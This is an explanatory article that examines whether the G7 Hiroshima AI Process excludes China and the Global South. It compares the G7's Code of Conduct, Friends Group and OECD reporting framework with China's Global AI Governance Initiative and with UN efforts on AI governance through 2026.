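# The critique of the G7 Hiroshima AI Process as a Western club that excludes China

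## The G7's Hiroshima AI Process and who takes part in it

Critics of the Hiroshima AI Process argue that a small club of rich, mostly Western countries wrote international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and left out China and most of the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. These critics include Chinese officials, Chinese state media and some analysts. Beijing has used the criticism to promote its own Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

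The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and used it to produce voluntary rules for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. To judge whether the process can fairly be called a club, it helps to ask who drafted the rules, who may join, and what outsiders lose. The same questions apply to the United Nations and to the bodies that China has proposed.

### How the G7 wrote the code

The G7, or Group of Seven, is an informal forum of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa call it a "non-enumerated" member in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (2025). A different country chairs the group each year. China has never been a member.

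Six of the seven countries are in Europe or North America, so "Western" fairly describes most of them. The label fits the AI process less well because Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, named the process after the city where it hosted the summit, and has led much of the outreach since.

Japan's part in the drafting also goes back further than 2023. *日本参与人工智能国际规则制定探究* (Jiang Tianjiao and Zhang Shuyan, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai of Japan's role in international AI rule-making, traces it to April 2016, when Japan proposed draft principles for AI research and development at a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu. Japanese experts presented the draft later that year at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy market economies, which adopted its own AI principles in 2019. Jiang and Zhang place Japan's AI industry in a second tier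 behind those of the United States and China. In their account, Japan made up for this by linking institutions, supplying them with draft texts and promoting its own light-touch regulation as a model.

Jiang and Zhang do not accuse the process of excluding China. They even recommend Japan's method to other countries with limited AI industries, and credit Japan with some independence from its partners. They argue that the G7 and the OECD mostly take democratic values in AI to mean things like privacy, fairness and accountability, while the Japanese debate adds equal public access to the technology and the autonomy of the home market, including models trained on Japanese text. But in their review of earlier research, they also describe Japan as treating the United States and Britain as its main partners in AI and seeking a leading place in Washington's Indo-Pacific alliances, which makes cooperation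 with China harder. "Western-aligned" would therefore be a more accurate label than "Western".

The drafting itself took about seven months. At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023 the leaders told their ministers to begin work on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. On 30 October the leaders published a statement with two documents attached: a set of guiding principles and the Code of Conduct, both for organisations developing advanced AI. On 1 December the digital ministers agreed a Comprehensive Policy Framework, which the leaders then endorsed. Habuka and Socol de la Osa list its four parts:

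- an OECD report on the opportunities and risks of generative AI;
- twelve principles for everyone involved with AI, including users;
- the Code of Conduct;
- joint projects, for example on labelling AI-generated content.

*Hiroshima AI Process*, a reference page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US research and advocacy group, summarises the 11 actions in the Code of Conduct. Under the code, developers should identify risks, watch for vulnerabilities after release, report publicly, share information and set up internal risk-management policies. They should also secure their systems, mark the origin of AI-generated content, fund safety research, apply AI to global problems, support technical standards and put safeguards on the data they use. The code is voluntary soft law, with no penalties and no authority to enforce it.

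Nothing in the G7 leaders' appeal prevents a Chinese company from adopting the code. The G7 (2023) statement of 30 October calls on "organizations developing advanced AI systems" to commit to it, without regard to nationality. A laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou could announce that it follows all 11 actions, but getting the announcement onto the official register is harder, for reasons given below.

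The same statement contains both the language critics object to and the language the G7 uses to answer them. The leaders speak of protecting "our shared principles including the rule of law and democratic values". They also affirm the need for "inclusive governance" and tell ministers to consult governments, academics, civil society and companies beyond the G7, including those in developing and emerging economies. When the leaders gave that instruction, they had already published the guiding principles and the code, and the ministers had two months left to finish the framework. The main text was therefore settled, and outsiders could comment only on what remained and on the later revisions the leaders promised.

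Habuka and Socol de la Osa see the narrow membership as an advantage. They write that because the G7 is a group of democracies, unlike the United Nations or the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, the process can serve human rights and the rule of law as well as safety. They also argue that most companies developing advanced AI are in G7 countries, so common rules there spare them duplicate compliance costs. Chinese critics start from the same facts but see the narrow membership as a flaw. The comparison with Britain's summit is awkward for the G7, though, because China took part and signed the joint declaration only days after the G7 had published its code. AI safety could be discussed with China present, so its exclusion from the G7 process resulted from the drafters' choice of forum.

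### The Friends Group

Japan's practical answer to the charge of exclusivity is the Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support what Japan calls the spirit of the process. Prime Minister Kishida Fumio launched it at an OECD ministerial meeting on 2 May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members. Japanese ministries present it as outreach, not as a reply to Beijing. Still, in its March 2025 slides, *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向*, the communications ministry describes the group's aim as building closer ties with many countries outside the G7, including developing countries.

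The Friends Group first met in person in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025, with senior officials from about 40 countries and regions. The meeting also launched a Partners' Community for companies and international organisations, with 16 founding members including Google, OpenAI and the World Bank. By October 2025 the Friends Group had 57 countries plus the European Union. The full list in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) breaks down by region as follows.

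| Region | Countries | Members in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 31 | All 27 EU states, Iceland, Norway, Serbia, United Kingdom |
| Asia | 11 | Brunei, Cambodia, India, Indonesia, Japan, Laos, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand, Vietnam |
| Latin America | 5 | Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico |
| Africa | 3 | Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria |
| Middle East | 3 | Israel, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
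| North America without Mexico | 2 | Canada, United States |
| Oceania | 2 | Australia, New Zealand |

More than half of the countries are European, and only three of Africa's 54 states are on the list. But it also includes India, the world's most populous country, and eight Southeast Asian countries, some with close ties to Beijing. Two of those eight, Vietnam and Laos, are one-party communist states, so Japan has not made the democratic values that G7 leaders cited in 2023 a condition of joining.

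The group had grown to 66 countries and regions by the time it met again in Tokyo in March 2026. Peru and Switzerland, which were not on the October list, sent ministers, and Brazil came as an observer, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends* (2026). Only 34 of the 66 members took part, and Japan was the only G7 country to send a minister. By August 2026 the group had 69 countries plus the European Union, as Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported for a Japanese news site in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*.

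China was not on the October 2025 list. The ministry mentions neither an invitation to Beijing nor a request from it in its published accounts of the two Tokyo meetings, so it is unclear whether China was kept out, declined to come or never asked to take part. A refused application would support the critics' charge of exclusion much more strongly than an invitation that Beijing ignored.

New members of the Friends Group endorse a finished text, since the code was already six months old when the group began, but they can still shape how others apply it. The action plan that the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) adopted in March consists of voluntary projects, and governments outside the G7 lead several of them. Egypt is among the hosts of seminars on AI governance. Singapore is working with Japan to compare the code with the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN),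 and Thailand is co-hosting a workshop with the OECD. Their role is limited, however, as the Thai workshop is meant to gather Southeast Asian views in order to align with the Hiroshima process and the OECD's principles, and the plan contains no project to reopen the code.

Japan has put money and diplomatic effort into widening participation in the process. *AI Diplomacy*, an overview of programmes by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes cooperation schemes with ASEAN and Central Asia, training in Africa, and a visit to Japan in March 2026 for AI officials from seven countries, including Brazil and the Philippines. The ministry openly seeks to promote "the global expansion of Japan's AI business" along with safe AI, and it divides its partners into "like-minded countries" and those of the Global South. The training may well be worth more to a government in Hanoi or Nairobi than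 a share in drafting 11 voluntary actions, but it does not give that government a share in the drafting, which is what the Chinese critique is about.

### The company reports

Companies take part through the reporting framework, a questionnaire that the OECD opened in February 2025 at the G7's request. Its first version had 39 questions on topics such as how an organisation tests for risks, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

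The OECD accepts reports on the code only from organisations based in an OECD member country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental body that the OECD supports), or a country that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. China is not an OECD member and appears to be in neither of the other two groups. If so, a company based in China can follow the code but cannot file a report on it. The rule does not mention ownership, so it is unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Singapore could report. A government's membership of the Friends Group does not make its country's companies eligible.

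Jiang and Zhang point out that the AI principles of the G20, a larger group of major economies that includes China, are identical to the OECD's. China has therefore already accepted the substance of the recommendation, so the barrier has little to do with the content of the rules. China could in principle open the register to its companies by adhering to the OECD's text, but it would then be signing up to the work of an organisation of which it is not a member.

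*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank Brookings, counts 24 reports filed by late November 2025. Japanese organisations filed nine and American ones seven. Canada and Germany had two each, and South Korea, Israel, Denmark and Romania had one each. None came from China, Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. The best-known organisations to file were American (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and Japanese (Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank).

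On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the reporting framework, with a simpler form for small companies and separate questions for organisations that build models, build applications or only use them. More than 50 organisations, many of them French, promised to complete it. The list published by the OECD (2026) includes Infosys of India but no company recognisable as Chinese. Akinai reports that 31 had completed the framework by 2 October. An organisation's home country must still be eligible, at least under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the guidance for the trial version.

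An ineligible company currently loses little. OECD staff check that a reporting organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but not whether the answers are true. A listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. A report also brings limited prestige, since about half of the 110 people working on AI who responded to a survey by Bogen and colleagues knew of the framework but not in any detail. The loss would grow if governments followed the study's recommendation to count a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. The eligibility rule would then affect who can sell to the governments of some 70 countries and regions.

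### Standing in late 2026

The G7 still supports the process. Its digital ministers praised the revised reporting framework in their declaration of 29 May 2026 and welcomed further Friends Group members from developing countries. They met again online on 20 October to discuss the security of frontier AI (the most capable models). According to Akinai's summary, the chair's statement builds on the Hiroshima process and lists the reporting framework among the existing tools governments should use. It also stresses the G7's "unique role" as a place for like-minded countries to coordinate.

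Two details of that October meeting support the critics. Japan's minister, Fujii Hisayuki, described the Friends Group as a means of sharing the G7's values globally, which makes its members an audience for those values. And the French chair had invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to discuss the protection of young people online, but the G7 members and the OECD discussed the other agenda item, frontier AI, without them. At least four of the five had already joined the Friends Group.

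## The charge of exclusivity and China's initiative of 2023

Since 2023 Chinese officials and state media have often accused rich countries of forming exclusive groups on AI, but most of these statements do not name the Hiroshima AI Process. Some attack the G7 without mentioning AI, and others attack "small clubs" in AI without mentioning the G7. Readers have often had to infer the link to the Hiroshima process, which is stronger for some statements than for others.

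### The first statements

The business magazine Caixin, the earliest Chinese outlet to name the process, appears to have done so neutrally. On 20 May 2023 it carried Bloomberg's *G-7 Leaders Agree to Set Up ‘Hiroshima Process’ to Govern AI* (2023), a news report on the leaders' plan for ministerial talks on generative AI.

On the same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson rejected "G7-dominated Western rules" and "exclusive small blocs" in answer to a question about the whole summit, rather than the AI process in particular. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on G7 Hiroshima Summit's Hyping up of China-related Issues* (2023) covers Taiwan, the East and South China Seas, Hong Kong, Xinjiang, Tibet, nuclear weapons and economic coercion, but does not mention AI.

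State newspapers made the same argument two days later, again without mentioning AI. *Manipulative G7 slammed for exclusiveness, against trend* (Global Times, 2023) and *New accusations seen as sign of G7's failure* (Zhang Yunbi, China Daily, 2023) both describe Japan's invitation of eight non-member countries to the summit as an attempt to draw them into a US-led camp. Critics who see outreach as recruitment are unlikely to accept the Friends Group as an answer to the charge of exclusivity, however many countries join it.

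China extended the charge to AI on 18 July 2023, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on the subject. According to the UN record, Britain named the Hiroshima process among its "important partners", and Japan's representative expressed pride in having launched it. Soon afterwards, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "certain developed countries" of building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony and of maliciously obstructing other countries' development. He did not name the Hiroshima process.

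Zhang may have meant only one country. Another English text of the speech, *Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), has the singular "a certain developed country", which would point to the United States, while the plural could include the whole G7. Sihao Huang, an Oxford doctoral student who wrote about the speech for the newsletter ChinaTalk, quotes the singular version and, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, takes the passage as a reference to US controls on semiconductor exports. On either reading, Zhang's complaint about clubs was that they obstruct technology. Zhang separately asked for developing countries to have more "decision-making power" over AI, which is closer to the objection that outsiders had no part in writing the G7's rules.

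### The Shanghai Institutes study

Chinese scholars set out the charge in more detail that October, in a study published by the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a government-affiliated think tank. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence*, accuse the United States, Britain and the Netherlands of trying to monopolise control of international AI rules. They list the bodies through which they believe Washington does this:

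- in defence, NATO, the AI Partnership for Defense and AUKUS, the US pact with Australia and Britain;
- in technical standards, a working group of the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia), the US-EU Trade and Technology Council and a US-India initiative on AI;
- in values, the Summit for Democracy and a task force of the Freedom Online Coalition.

Neither the G7 nor the Hiroshima process is on the list, although the study covers events up to July 2023, two months after the process began. The process may have been left out because it seemed too new to matter or was not considered one of Washington's instruments. The study recommends that China seek dialogue with Japan, as well as with the United States and European countries.

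Lu and colleagues use "small circle" even for large groups that include China. They fault a summit on military AI in The Hague in February 2023 for following a Western agenda, because the organisers did not invite Russia. But the Dutch hosts had invited more than 80 countries, and Lu and colleagues later note that over 60, including China, signed a joint statement there. Their complaint seems to be mainly about who sets the agenda, so inviting more countries would not resolve it.

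The paper also concedes that developing countries have little influence partly because their AI industries are less advanced and partly because they lack "motivation and awareness", so some countries may have been absent from rule-making without being excluded.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced China's own proposal on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting on China's overseas infrastructure programme. The full text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), names no rival forum or country. Four passages bear on membership:

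- Every country should have the same right to build and use AI, whatever its "size, strength, or social system".
- China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries from developing AI.
- It also opposes disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".
- Developing countries should have more of a voice, and China supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on setting up an international institution to govern AI.

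By referring to social systems, the initiative rejects democracy as a condition of access. But the right it protects is to develop and use the technology, not to help write the rules. The clause on exclusive groups is similarly limited to groups formed to obstruct others. It would apply to a voluntary code that any company may follow only if the G7 had meant the code to hold other countries back, or if the code had that effect.

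The passage on voice and the United Nations applies better to the Hiroshima process, as does an earlier call for rules "based on broad consensus". But in the text, China supports only discussions about a UN institution and does not deny other groups the right to write rules in the meantime.

Much of the rest of the initiative could appear in a G7 document. China calls for testing based on risk, protection of personal data, traceable systems and human control, and includes democracy and freedom among "humanity's common values". The two sides disagree more about membership and access to technology than about what precautions developers should take.

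### Chip controls or the G7 code?

One day before Xi's announcement, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's A800 and H800, International Business Times reported. The G7 published its Code of Conduct 12 days after the announcement. The timing does not show whether China was responding to the chip controls or to the G7 process. Chinese officials are unlikely to have written the initiative overnight, and the G7 code was not yet public, but the officials had known for months about both the earlier chip controls and the Hiroshima process.

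The wording is better evidence. The clause on supply chains and coercive measures clearly refers to chips, not to the Hiroshima code, which is voluntary and carries no penalties. Complaints about obstruction also predate the Hiroshima process. Huang found one in a paper on AI ethics that China's foreign ministry submitted in Geneva in November 2022, six months before the summit.

Officials' later explanations support this reading. At a briefing in Beijing on 24 November 2023, Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator, condemned the "malicious blockade" of the AI supply chain. Gao asked how countries that could not develop AI together could govern it together, according to a transcript in Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*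 (2023), a summary issued on launch day, offers some evidence against this reading, because it kept the line about exclusive groups but left out the one about monopolies and coercive measures.

The passage on developing countries and the United Nations looks like a response to the Western-led forums of that autumn, since chip controls do not explain it. Huang calls the timing "striking" because the British AI summit and the next stage of the Hiroshima process were both approaching. Huang thinks China wanted to resist the chip controls and win support among developing countries. The Hiroshima process was therefore probably one target of the initiative, but not the main one.

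Naoko Eto, a China specialist at the Institute of Geoeconomics in Tokyo, puts more weight on China's standing in the world. In *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives*, Eto places the AI proposal beside Xi's earlier initiatives on development, security and civilisation. Eto thinks the proposal lets China, which has cutting-edge technology, set itself apart from other industrialised nations and speak as a developing one. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, similarly expects the initiative to strengthen China's leadership among developing countries and perhaps bring it business there.

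Neither Huang nor Eto concludes that the West should keep China out. Huang argues that democracies are obliged to give developing countries a voice, and that it would be harmful if those countries had a voice only in forums where China has undue leverage. Eto thinks other countries need to bring China into an international framework and could start with shared rules on watermarks for AI-generated images.

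### How China promoted the initiative

The November briefing was part of the promotion. An association under the foreign ministry's direction hosted it for Chinese reporters and journalists from countries including the United States, Britain and Japan. In Global Times' *China-proposed Global AI Governance Initiative receives positive feedback* (2023), Gao reported that some developing countries did not want "only a small number of developed countries" to decide AI rules. The article does not name these countries, so it is weak evidence of what their governments thought.

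State media repeated the message that month with small changes. A China Daily article that the Asia News Network republished as *AI for good* (2023) warned against "exclusive small clubs for technological hegemony", a phrase closer to Zhang Jun's speech than to the initiative. In Global Times' *Leading experts hail China's initiative on AI governance* (2023), Zeng Yi, a Chinese member of the UN's advisory body on AI, praised the initiative for supporting the UN's coordinating role. Neither article mentions the Hiroshima process by name.

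Later versions of the charge are often just as general:

- In December 2024 China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI, as Minlu Zhang (2024) reported in *UN envoy urges equitable AI tech access to bridge North-South divide*.
- In September 2025 a vice foreign minister called for "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits", according to *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025).
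- Also in 2025, China's delegation to the OPCW, the international chemical weapons watchdog, objected to a few countries monopolising AI development and governance.
- Xi said again in July 2026 that governing AI should be a global effort, as Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*.

Chinese writers who give examples of exclusion may cite bodies other than the Hiroshima process. In a China Daily opinion article, *Can't leave China out of AI*, Li and Li (2024) point to the network of AI safety institutes launched around the Seoul summit of May 2024 and to a binding AI treaty that 57 countries and regions had signed. They describe China's absence as a deliberate choice to stay away from "Global West-centric" rule-making, yet they end by insisting that China must not be excluded. Both claims could be true of different bodies, but a country that chooses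 to stay away has a weaker complaint than one that is turned away. Jiang and Zhang do name the Hiroshima process in their study, but they do not complain that China was excluded.

### China at Bletchley

Britain invited China to its AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Former prime minister Liz Truss asked the government to reconsider, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a "means of state control" (quoted in Eto). Rishi Sunak's government went ahead, and China's vice science minister, Wu Zhaohui, spoke at the opening session. China joined 27 other countries and the EU in signing the Bletchley Declaration, an agreement to cooperate on AI safety.

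Chinese state media presented the invitation as both recognition and a slight. Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) called China "too big to ignore" and quoted a Chinese legal scholar who thought China could speak for the Global South. It also reported that Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said it "might not be appropriate" for China to join some sessions for like-minded countries. Another Chinese expert took this as proof that the West was still forming a "small circle" against China.

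The state magazine Beijing Review emphasized the restriction more. In *Rules or barriers?*, Liang (2023) wrote that Britain had invited China only to the first day and that nearly all the countries invited to the second were "like-minded". Liang feared that countries and companies ahead in AI would write rules to protect their lead, at the expense of the Global South. Horsfall was more positive in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* called the invitation and the declaration a clear sign of progress.

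The UK hosted the Bletchley summit, and all seven G7 countries signed its declaration alongside China, which weakens any claim that they refused to discuss AI safety with China. But Dowden's remark is direct evidence that the host wanted to hold some discussions without China. Global Times had better grounds for its charge about Bletchley than the foreign ministry's May 2023 statement provides for the charge about Hiroshima.

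### Four separate claims

People who call the Hiroshima process a Western club may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| China had no seat when the G7 wrote the rules. | A list of the governments that did the drafting |
| Most developing countries had no seat. | The same list, and a record of whether their comments changed the text |
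| The G7 left China out to hold it back. | Documents or statements showing that aim |
| Only the United Nations can make legitimate AI rules. | An argument that even voluntary rules need universal membership |

China and the developing countries are not members of the G7, so they had no seat in the Hiroshima process. Supporters of the process can also worry about this exclusion. In the World Economic Forum article *Diverging paths to AI governance*, Callegari and Alaamer (2025) warn about AI rules made outside the Global South but recommend the Hiroshima process as common ground. The consultations that the G7 leaders ordered would show that outsiders had real influence only if passages of the text changed as a result.

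The evidence that the G7 meant to hold China back is circumstantial. In the communiqué of the summit that launched the process, G7 leaders also promised to counter China's "malign practices", including illegitimate technology transfer, and the United States was restricting chip sales to China. But a voluntary code that Chinese companies are free to follow would be a poor way to slow them down. The G7 had also met without China for decades, so China's absence can be explained without reference to AI. A record of G7 officials rejecting a wider forum in order to slow Chinese AI would be direct evidence.

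China's own conduct does not fit the strict principle that only the United Nations can make legitimate rules. China signed the statements at The Hague and Bletchley, neither of which was a UN meeting. In August 2023 Xi proposed an AI study group within BRICS, then a group of five emerging economies: Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Brazil took a more moderate position at the Security Council in July 2023, one that is compatible with a role for the G7. Its ambassador called the General Assembly the "best suited" forum because every state belongs to it, and warned against concentrating the debate in the much smaller Security Council.

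### The case for small groups

The usual defence of the G7 is that like-minded countries agree faster. In their statement of 1 December, the G7 digital ministers (2023) presented the finished framework as proof that democracies can act quickly to lead on new technology. *Advancing the G7's Relationship with Africa through AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that many global institutions have worked badly since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It describes the G7 as a "small club" of democracies that was remarkably effective on AI in 2023.

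*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network of separate forums can keep up with AI better than one central body can. This supports having the G7 as one forum among several, but doesn't give it a special claim to write rules for everyone else.

Speed alone is a weak reason for leaving China out. The G7 finished its code a little over five months after the Hiroshima summit. Britain was still discussing whether to invite China in June 2023, yet 28 countries, including China, had signed its declaration by 1 November. The bigger difference is that the declaration is a general promise to cooperate, while the code lists 11 actions for developers. Agreeing on specifics may well be easier among allies, though the G7 also made it easier by keeping the code voluntary.

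Speed also matters less once a text exists, so a small group can write the first version quickly and then let others help revise it. CSIS praises the small club but still urges the G7 to bring in the African Union.

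## The United Nations as the alternative

China proposes that, instead of small groups making international AI rules, countries write them in the United Nations, where all 193 member states have a seat and developing countries are the majority. In July 2024, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, Associated Press). China also emphasises the UN because of concerns about national sovereignty, according to Kong (2025) in *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance*, a briefing from Singapore.

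Critics of the UN route say China favours it out of self-interest. Only governments vote in the General Assembly, so companies and civil society groups can lobby there but cannot decide anything. China can also expect more support at the UN than among wealthy democracies, partly because it works closely with the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. The Trump administration similarly does not want international organisations to write standards that adversaries such as China and Russia could shape, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

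Both explanations may be true. A government can choose a forum because it expects to do well there and still be right that the forum is more representative. The G7 countries also picked a forum where they expected to agree, and governments had the final say over their code too. But China's argument holds only for UN bodies in which every state has a seat. China complained about "exclusive small clubs" at a July 2023 meeting of the Security Council, which has 15 members and gives China a veto.

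### The count of 118 countries

The best evidence that AI rule-making has left out the Global South is a count in the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert group formed in October 2023. The experts looked at seven international initiatives outside the UN and recorded which states were party to each:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019);
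- the G20's AI principles (2019);
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024);
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022);
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023);
- the ministerial declaration of the Seoul AI summit (2024).

The G7 statement almost certainly represents the Hiroshima process, on which the digital ministers issued a statement that December. Seven countries were party to all seven initiatives, 68 to at least one but not all, and 118 to none. Nearly all of the 118 are in Africa, Asia, the Pacific, Latin America or the Caribbean.

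| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The seven countries with a full score are the members of the G7, partly because one of the seven initiatives was a G7 statement, which only G7 members could be party to. Two countries outside the G7 were party to all six of the other initiatives, so nine countries would have had a full score if the experts had left the G7 statement out.

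Removing the G7 statement would leave the figure of 118 unchanged, because every G7 country was also party to the other six initiatives. The figure is therefore evidence about international AI rule-making in general, and the Hiroshima process is only one example of the pattern.

China is not among the 118 either. It accepted the G20 principles and signed at Bletchley, but appears to be party to none of the other five initiatives. Kong writes that Beijing chose not to endorse the Seoul summit's declaration because it thought the text left out the views of China and developing countries. The count supports a complaint from a country such as Malawi much better than one from China.

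It is also a narrow measure of influence. For six of the seven initiatives, the experts counted governments that had endorsed a text, whether or not they had helped to write it. They left out regional work, such as that of the African Union and ASEAN, and UN texts, including a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. Their count ends in mid-2024, before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where, according to Kong, China and 60 other countries signed a declaration that the United States and Britain did not.

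The biggest later change to the Hiroshima process is that its Friends Group has grown to 69 countries. If membership counted as endorsement, the process would go from the narrowest of the seven initiatives to one of the widest. But the group's members are disproportionately European, and almost all European countries were already involved. Even if the group's three African members in October 2025 all came from the 48 uninvolved African states, 45 would have remained outside. The advisory body had warned in a footnote that opening processes such as Hiroshima to new supporters might not make them representative quickly or widely enough.

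The advisory body was a UN group recommending new UN institutions, so it was not neutral about the remedy. But it did not argue that only the UN can make legitimate rules. It called selective groups "understandable at an early stage" and wrote that the UN need not perform every function itself.

### Two resolutions in 2024

In 2024, before the advisory body reported, the United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution on AI and co-sponsored the other's.

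| | US-led resolution | China-led resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| Purpose | Promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that helps with sustainable development | Help developing countries build the skills, infrastructure and institutions to develop and use AI |
| Countries that first sponsored the draft | 55, including the whole G7 | 28, none of them in the G7 |
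| Co-sponsors at adoption | 123, including China | More than 140, including the United States |
| Manner of adoption | Without a vote | Without a vote |

Many developing countries backed both texts. South Africa was a first sponsor of the American draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), and later joined the Chinese one, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). Nigeria and Pakistan were first sponsors of the Chinese draft and also joined the American one. Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were first sponsors of both. But India sponsored only the American text, while Russia and Barbados sponsored only the Chinese one.

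Both resolutions also cover human rights, safety, technology transfer and help for poorer countries. The American text has more on safeguards, including measures to find and reduce risks before developers release a system. The Chinese text has more on training, joint laboratories and funding. In it, the Assembly also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". According to Lederer, Fu connected that phrase to a US proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips, and urged Washington to lift what Fu called sanctions. The Chinese resolution thus included China's complaint about access to technology, in language mild enough for the United States to co-sponsor it.

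Neither resolution made the UN the place where countries write AI rules. The US resolution contains no rules, no plan for a treaty and no proposal for international governance, as the American Society of International Law's note *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024) points out. Fu told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, but China's resolution, as adopted, gives the UN a "central and coordinating role" only in international development cooperation. It also refers to AI governance "processes and forums" in the plural, and calls for developing countries to have a meaningful part in them. A G7 country could agree to all of this without giving up the Hiroshima process.

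Bloomberg (2024) called the Chinese resolution "largely symbolic" and part of a tug of war between Beijing and Washington. The long lists of co-sponsors do show that the two governments could work together on AI at the UN in 2024, but non-binding texts without specific duties are easy to agree on.

### The scientific panel and the American objection

The advisory body recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue, among other things. Governments committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024. The General Assembly settled the terms on 26 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*. Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations.

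By then, US policy had changed under President Trump. Nextgov reported that his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opposed AI governance frameworks made by international bodies but supported "likeminded nations working together". In September 2025, the week the UN launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). He repeated the message in February 2026 and argued that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

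The American position partly supports China's critique, because a government that rejects the UN's universal forum while supporting work among like-minded countries is defending the arrangement Beijing objects to. But the American argument is mostly about bureaucracy and control, so it would also apply to a G7 body with real powers.

The disagreement came to a vote on 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.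 Ukraine supported the panel but objected to an expert nominated by Russia.

US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour along with China and Russia, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. The European Union welcomed the panel in a statement that Canada joined. At least four G7 members (Canada, France, Germany and Italy) therefore publicly supported a UN body on AI that the United States opposed, which makes it harder to describe the G7 as a bloc that wants to keep AI out of the UN.

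China pressed its main theme at the meeting, asking the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that the United States had forced a vote. Britain's delegate instead urged the experts to publish their procedures for writing reports, weighing evidence and handling disagreements.

### The Geneva Dialogue

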